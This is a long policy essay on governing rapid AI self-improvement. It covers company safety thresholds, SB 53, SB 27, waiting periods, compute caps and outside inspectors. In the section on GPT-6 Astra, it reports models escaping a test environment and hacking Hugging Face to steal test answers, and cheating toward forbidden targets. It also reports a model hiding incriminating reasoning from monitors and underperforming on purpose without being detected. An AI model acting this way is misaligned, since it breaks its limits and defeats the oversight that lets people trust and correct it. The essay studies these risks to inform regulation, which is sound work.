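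How a company divides its compute between uses is probably the most promising single trigger. It would show the company moving chips towards running AI systems that do research, and the evidence would come from machine logs rather than opinions. The paper also suggests it as one of four indicators that governments could collect confidentially. Companies would first have to build systems that sort their compute by use.

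### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The listed response is tighter security. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

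*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both Critical tests come too late. This is hard to dispute for the test of speed. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could make as much progress before it had to stop as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Acceleration would add to that total. With the average values of λ and β used earlier, research that had reached five times today's pace would be going more than 20 times as fast three months later.

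The critique proposes halting when an independent body finds that AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take human experts two months. This is a clearer trigger, but measuring it directly would mean paying experts to spend two months on each task, so testers would probably have to extrapolate from shorter ones.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for achieving two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has one level for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for a model that can automate the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost. Doubling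 the pace of progress would therefore reach Anthropic's higher threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's first level, but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that this difference already matters, although METR used a different measure of progress and a different baseline.

All three companies have revised their frameworks, and some revisions weakened them. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Since April 2025 it has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm the rival's release, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic rewrote its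 policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that doing so would let less careful developers set the pace.

Revising thresholds is sometimes reasonable. The American circuit breakers work better because of changes made after 2010, but regulators made those changes, and the new levels were stricter. A similar rule for AI could let a developer tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only with outside consent.

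### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into duties. The two American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU code's duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 operations.

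Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to capability when software is improving quickly. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, in 18 months a developer could match what 10^26 operations achieve today with about 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. The rules would still cover the largest developers' bigger models, but might not cover a smaller model built for research.

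The rules also only partly cover internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rule | Duties that touch internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | No definition of "extensively", a word that decides which internal use counts; no register of covered developers |
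| RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | The same undefined word; no whistleblower protection; covers only New York |
| EU AI Act and code | Appear to apply once a company puts a system into service for its own use; incident reports throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports fall due only when a model goes on the market |

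Lawmakers borrowed the structure of these rules from product regulation, in which a company finishes a product, sells it, and is responsible for the harm it does to customers. An internal research model may have no finished version. Staff can keep training it, connect it to other systems and let it launch training runs, often without the safeguards that a public version would have. The companies mostly decide which of these changes are large enough to report. Journalists and researchers examine a released model and users complain about it, but regulators learn about an internal one only from the company. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

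None of the three rules sets a level of research automation at which a developer must slow down or stop. Companies can set their own thresholds, as Kwon and Casper point out. California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, which gives some force to voluntary promises. But OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law, and that document is separate from its *Preparedness Framework* and only partly overlaps with it. The promise to halt in the *Preparedness Framework* may therefore not be legally enforceable.

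### What happened when a model reached the top level

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time, to the cybersecurity skills of GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. OpenAI promises to respond with the same halt as for self-improvement.

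The first argument was about two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several outside experts who thought this met the Critical definition. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time but later confirmed that it had rated Sol only High.

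What followed took less than a month:

- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused the Astra work that fell short of new security rules and let the rest continue.
- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face hack, not to Astra's rating.
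- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and declared, in the same post, that its safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released Astra.

OpenAI probably kept its promise as literally written. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and it spent August specifying them. It also gave up compute for the new monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much as the activity it covered. But anyone who had read "halt further development" would have expected work on Astra to stop, and much of it never stopped.

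A bigger problem is that OpenAI had not published beforehand what a Critical model needed to score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's improvements over Sol were enough. The improvements were large. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, with tempting ways to cheat, Sol went for the forbidden targets 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but *Path to Astra*, which announced the rating, still linked to the 2025 version.

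OpenAI also made every decision itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This arrangement had already caused a dispute in February, when experts accused the company of skipping the safeguards against misalignment required by a High cyber rating. OpenAI answered that these applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. Even who does the assessing is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies. Outside auditors are the obvious remedy, provided they have enough access.

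According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating details out of its written reasoning, and it could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers asked it to. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. A model that underperformed without being told to could stay below any threshold based on test scores.

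OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared thresholds would be harder for one company to move, and would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. But OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold, the evidence needed to pass it or who would judge that evidence.

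The company has also built something much closer to a circuit breaker. Under safeguards it published on 18 November, it trains its frontier models offline, with an automatic stop if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop works for the same reason as the stock-market rule, because a machine can check at once whether a model has connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI took more than three weeks to judge whether "Critical" applied.

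### How a quarterly test misses a fast rise

Even an honest developer with a good indicator can respond too late if it measures too rarely. By Anthropic's figures, AI completed 1% of research work with little supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If the share follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, as the spread of new technology often does, the odds (that work divided by all other work) double about once a month. Suppose also that a law imposes a duty when the share reaches 10%, and that the company tests at the end of each quarter and needs six weeks to report the result and get a decision.

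| Date | Share of work AI completes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1% | The company tests and finds nothing to report |
| End of June | 8% | The company tests and is still below the trigger |
| About 12 July | 10% | The share passes the trigger and nobody notices |
| End of September | 42% | The company tests and discovers the rise |
| Mid-November | 67% | The duty begins |

A duty meant to apply when AI did a tenth of a company's work would not take effect until AI did two-thirds. With monthly tests and two-week decisions, it would take effect at about 20%. Lowering the trigger would also help, but on the original schedule legislators would need a trigger of about 4% to be sure of acting before AI did half the work. Few people would see a problem at 4%, and a company might stay at that level for years without an intelligence explosion.

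SB 53's summaries are quarterly, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under EU rules OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months, and must revise them sooner if further training changes what a model can do. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last, so any fixed schedule would fall further behind. It would be safer to require a new test after a set amount of progress, such as each doubling of training efficiency.

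### A one-month pause and a convention

Countries can make threshold commitments too. In the most ambitious proposal, the United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month at the start of an intelligence explosion, and to hold a convention during that month on how to govern what comes next. A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well, though the United States would probably have the final say. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the protection of democracy once armies no longer need human soldiers, and the rights of digital minds.

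The panel would have to choose a moment when the danger was clear but no country was yet so far ahead that it could ignore the others. The plan helps by turning a gradual process into an event. Politicians find it easier to respond to a date than to a trend, and researchers could prepare for a convention they knew was coming. By then, AI systems might be good enough to help the delegates think.

The leading country might agree to pause even though it would have the least reason to stop, because rivals who expect a share in the settlement have less reason to steal its models or attack its data centres. A month's pause would also leave most of its lead intact if that lead was much longer than a month. If the lead was only six weeks, though, a pause that rivals ignored would use up most of it.

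If the panel took two months to agree, the convention would open well into the intelligence explosion, so the pause would have to start automatically and the panel would need to meet often. A false alarm would be much less serious, since it would waste only a month. Governments that signed only because they never expected an intelligence explosion would be the least prepared to keep their word when one began.

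The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the United Nations Charter, even though the great powers had drafted much of it the year before. A convention on the intelligence explosion would have only one month and far more to cover, so governments would need to draft most of the treaties before the pause began.

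## Limits on the speed of automated AI research

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories now number 1,386 and include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

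The 2023 letter asked companies to stop training their largest models. The 2026 signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. That request commits nobody to anything yet, which may be why so many senior people signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing those tools themselves before the government got involved.

By December, people had worked out two such limits in some detail. A waiting period is a minimum time before a developer may use a new model to improve later ones. A compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to research that raises capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has done much of the analysis of both. Its *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive, so a limit can be scored by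 how long it delays them.

### How a waiting period works

Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer and because the Hugging Face hack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, but he did not propose specific figures.

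The number came in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The difficulty is deciding where to draw the line. Developers have used AI for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involved or able to follow the work, which he thinks no company should allow. A waiting period avoids having to list which research tasks AI may do. It works like this:

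1. A developer finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones, and the clock starts.
2. During the wait, the developer may test the model, but may not use it to make future models more capable.
3. Research continues with older models whose waits are over.
4. When the wait ends, the new model can join the research.

Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that safety and security teams may use the new model during that time. Amodei has said the company might lengthen its wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference between Anthropic's wait and Amodei's recommendation to competition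 and pressure from investors.

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what counts as a new model. If only "significantly greater" capabilities trigger the wait, a developer could improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. A California bill, SB 27, would restart the waiting period whenever the developer changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer that trains continuously would then have to freeze a copy and wait out the period before using that copy for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions another version, based on capability, in which a developer could use any model no more capable than its best model of some months earlier.

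### Why the delay differs from the wait

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how much delay Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait per generation of Claude might add. He supposed that six more generations would lead to an AI system nobody could stop, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He called this optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Research would continue on the previous model, so the true figure is lower.

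Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, building a model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and the developer must wait 14 days before using a new model for research. The first new model still arrives on day 120, because the developer builds it with a model already in use. Research then continues at the old speed for 14 days, completing 14 of the 120 days' work that the second model requires. The remaining 106 days' work takes 53 days at double speed. The 14-day wait therefore delays the second model by only seven days, from day 180 to day 187.

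| New model | Arrival with no wait | Arrival with a 14-day wait | Arrival with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 210 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 270 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 300 |
| Fifth | Day 233 | Day 261 | Day 330 |
| Sixth | Day 236 | Day 268 | Day 345 |

By the sixth model, the 14-day waits have delayed the developer by 32 days and the 60-day waits by 109, compared with 84 and 360 days if research stopped during all six waits. The developer keeps working with a slower model during each wait, so it loses only the difference in speed. A 14-day wait for a model that is 25% faster would delay it by less than three days. Waits matter more as research speeds up. Near the end of the example, new models arrive faster than the 60-day waits expire, so the developer has to build the sixth model with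 the third.

The equation used earlier gives infinite progress about 19 months after full automation because it assumes that better software immediately supplies more research labour. With a 60-day wait, the labour available on any day would come from software that existed 60 days earlier. Progress could still become extremely fast, but the equation would no longer give an infinite result.

More realistic models give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect on earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.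 A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Later milestones are delayed more because more waits have accumulated by then.

These two sets of results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and Lifland belongs to the project. Lifland also stresses that the figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

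In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tested one assumption behind such forecasts, which is how fast AI improves at research judgment that is hard to measure, such as whether a gain on a test is useful in practice. In a model derived from the AI Futures Project's, assuming slower improvement in that skill delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. None of the waiting periods in these estimates adds nearly as much time.

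### How a compute cap works

A compute cap limits how much research can be done, because experiments and the AI systems that design and run them both need chips. A waiting period instead controls which model does the research.

Enforcing a cap requires knowing how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose "verified compute allocation disclosure". The company logs every job on its chips, including details such as who started it, which chips and data it used, and which model it ran. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the result.

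Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a made-up company before and after a cut in research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The hard part is defining capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A looser rule would let a company relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work. But their rule also penalises some useful safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so it would use up part of the company's allowance. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

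Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. Because a fixed cap limits only a share of compute, the amount allowed for research grows with the total. If total compute grows by 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes, a company that cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15% would be using as much compute for it as before in about 17 months. A regulator could tighten the cap as the total grew, but companies would probably fight each reduction.

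Companies could also cheat. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on outside compute that never appears in the log, and about capabilities research that a company labels as something else. Staff who are short of compute may mislabel work without lying, by convincing themselves that a borderline project doesn't count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would not withstand this pressure, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. They want the figures to appear eventually in financial disclosures, where executives would have more to lose from a false statement.

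### Comparing the limits

In November, Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

| Limit | Modelled delay | What a checker has to establish | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months, depending on the milestone | Which model did each piece of research | Early use of its best research tool |
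| Compute cap of 15% | About a year | What each job was for | Most of its research compute, though it can sell that compute to customers |
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | That no large run is under way | Six weeks on one model |

All the delay figures in the table come from the AI Futures Project, so an error in its understanding of AI research could affect every row.

The last row can be consistent with Amodei's own description of the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks on one product matters commercially, but Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and can use them in the postponed run, so capabilities arrive only slightly later. Lifland thinks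 the estimate of two to three days is a little too low. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the training runs builds up a stock of unused improvements, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities later or be stolen.

The modelled delay doesn't account for how Anthropic used the time. Amodei says the postponement let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Parekh, more than 100 additional technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work. Their move could slow research more than the postponement itself, at least until AI can replace them.

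A cap takes most of the chips away from research on the first day, while a waiting period hardly matters at first but slows the feedback loop once AI does the research. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They consider the choice close enough that if one is clearly more feasible, people should push for that one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to reallocating compute.

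A waiting period needs most of the same records as a cap. It is somewhat easier to check, because people can dispute a job's purpose more easily than which model ran it. But if safety teams may use the new model during the wait, someone still has to decide whether a project is really about safety. Lifland points out that a checker would also have to account for all of the company's compute, because a barred model could be running on unmonitored chips. A company might also get around the wait by having an outside customer do research with the new model and pass back the results.

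Caps cost more, but the company can earn money from the compute they free. It is less clear whether slowing research is the best way to improve safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. However, the model excludes long slowdowns because its regulator cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline, so this result is weaker evidence against caps than it seems. The starting risks of 75% and 25% are also assumptions.

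### Two bills

The strictest limit is in the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and use of frontier models, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. As of late September, Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill with journalists.

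The ban would need a careful definition of self-improvement. If it covered only models that rebuilt themselves with no human involved, it would not affect today's research, however fast that became. If it covered any use of AI to improve AI, companies would have to stop practices that go back years. Amodei proposed the waiting period to draw a line between these extremes.

SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, combines a compute cap with a waiting period. From 1 April 2027, both would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 computing operations. During the waiting period, a developer could train and test the new model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research or use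 the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models. From July 2027, a state agency could impose other limits on the rate of progress or set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

The bill does not yet say how large the cap would be or how long the wait would last. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might optimistically buy a year or so. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, but they also list serious weaknesses:

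- A developer could do its research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.
- Outside checks of the reported compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Each developer could choose its own way of counting operations, and would have a reason to choose whichever made its research look smallest.
- Start-ups could use the newest models for AI research without any wait and pass the results back to the developer.

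Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for small models. They think a newly trained small model can probably already beat the larger, older models that a wait of several months would leave available. Whether it can depends on how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a model just under the limit would match one trained with 10^26 operations about 15 months earlier. At twice that pace, the gap would be seven or eight months. Small models would therefore be a poor way to evade a 60-day wait for now, but they would become a better one as progress accelerated, when the wait is supposed to matter most. Basing the exemption on a model's capability would avoid the problem, but someone would have to measure that capability.

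The fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation per day, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A million dollars a day would hardly deter a company that spends billions on research. The starting date is ambitious for a bill introduced in December, but Lifland and colleagues fear it could be too late. Their median forecasts for the full automation of AI research all fall in 2027, the earliest in May.

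### Too little, too costly or too vague

Besides objecting to the arithmetic, Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. He also thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei replies that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

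The estimates support Häggström's view that the present measures gain little time. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. A 14-day wait gains about a month. The better defence of the wait is that Anthropic can learn how to run one before a longer one becomes necessary, and Lifland values the commitment partly as practice. For that purpose, publishing what went wrong matters more than the length of the first wait.

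*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could pause alone. It would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others did not follow. This answers part of Amodei's objection, because the company would not give up its lead permanently. It would still lose ground during the pause, and nobody knows how long it would need to wait to see whether others would follow.

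In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably lead to a long slump, because AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart. This objection is weaker against a cap, since a capped company would have more compute to sell. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States would keep its advantage over China if it slowed down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute.

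The largest drawback of limiting the speed of research is probably that it delays AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. A year's delay that caused half that many deaths would kill about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could easily believe that a year of good safety research would do that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because the total risk would be smaller than the reduction needed.

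Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents can therefore attack plans that nobody has proposed, supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive, and hurried policymakers may adopt a flawed version. Leicht wrote in mid-November, before Amodei proposed a number of days and before California had a bill. The objection is now narrower but still important. SB 27 sets out who must comply and what they may do, but omits the two numbers that would determine how much it slows anyone down.

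### Should the limits depend on safety evidence?

A waiting period or a cap can apply whether or not a model seems dangerous. Amodei also wants rules that block a developer from training or using more capable models unless its safety and security have improved to match. Under these rules, a company that made real progress on alignment could move faster, which would give it a reason to invest in alignment. Society would also not give up benefits by slowing down a safe model.

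Lifland prefers fixed limits for now because the science of assessing risk is too immature. Without them, regulators would have to make disputed judgments about every important model, and companies would have strong reasons to argue. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this concern, since OpenAI needed more than three weeks to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold the company had set. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, because the alternative is to trust the companies' judgment.

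A fixed limit treats careful and careless developers alike, which is unfair, but it doesn't rely on evidence nobody yet knows how to produce. It seems best to start with a fixed limit and adjust it later based on safety evidence. A regulator could tighten the limit on a strong suspicion but should require much better evidence to loosen it.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes amending Amodei's plan so that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days. This would give millions of people a chance to notice problems that the company's own tests had missed. It would also show the public what the leading companies had built. The public might not find out otherwise, because a company in an intelligence explosion would have less and less reason to release its best systems.

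The obvious danger is that criminals would get access too. Patel replies that if a company's monitoring cannot catch a user building a biological weapon, the company should not trust that monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its successor. The comparison is imperfect, because a model might work honestly for its developer and still be dangerous when a stranger uses it. But it sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Under Patel's rule, it would also have to wait before using those models to improve their successors.

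## Inspectors inside companies and the power to stop a model

A speed limit means little unless someone outside the company can tell whether the company is keeping to it and act when it isn't. For a safety problem to lead to action, someone has to notice it and report it to a person whose job does not depend on the project, and somebody needs the power to order a stop. The company needs a way to appeal, because inspectors make mistakes and governments have motives of their own. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, everyone with a say in the decision worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

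People who want to change this usually point to banks, where government supervisors work on site, or to nuclear plants, which have resident inspectors.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Federal examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. They can read any record and question any officer under oath. When they find a problem, they tell the bank's managers and directors and set a date to fix it by. If the bank misses the date, the examiners' agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In an emergency, the order takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside.

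The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant. They can go anywhere on the site without notice, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. They report to the commission, which can shut a plant immediately and hold a hearing afterwards if the owner asks for one. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

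The inspectors' independence comes mostly from rules about jobs and money. Nuclear inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate and must leave a plant after seven years. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The nuclear commission and the supervisor of national banks both get most of their money from the companies they inspect. This is less of a conflict of interest than it might seem, because the fees are compulsory and a company cannot choose a more lenient inspector. Before the financial crisis, however, savings banks could switch regulators by changing their type of charter. One of those regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got more than a tenth of its income from a single lender, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency.

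Inspectors with good access and strong powers can still fail. In 2012 about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, and they missed the bets that cost the bank more than $6 billion. Supervisors noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not make it fix them, and 31 of their warnings were still open when it collapsed in March 2023. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let the plant run until mid-February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

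### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a national inspection system for frontier AI in the United States is a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

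1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

If the outside auditor finds something alarming, the report goes to the board committee, where the accord's reporting chain ends. OpenAI already had internal assessors and a board committee when it rated Astra, so the accord's main addition is the outside auditor.

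The accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

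The accord promises an outside auditor, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the same firm that designed them, and the two could agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the gap is real. By comparison, US law has barred accounting firms since 2002 from keeping the books of the listed companies they audit.

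### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September, Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

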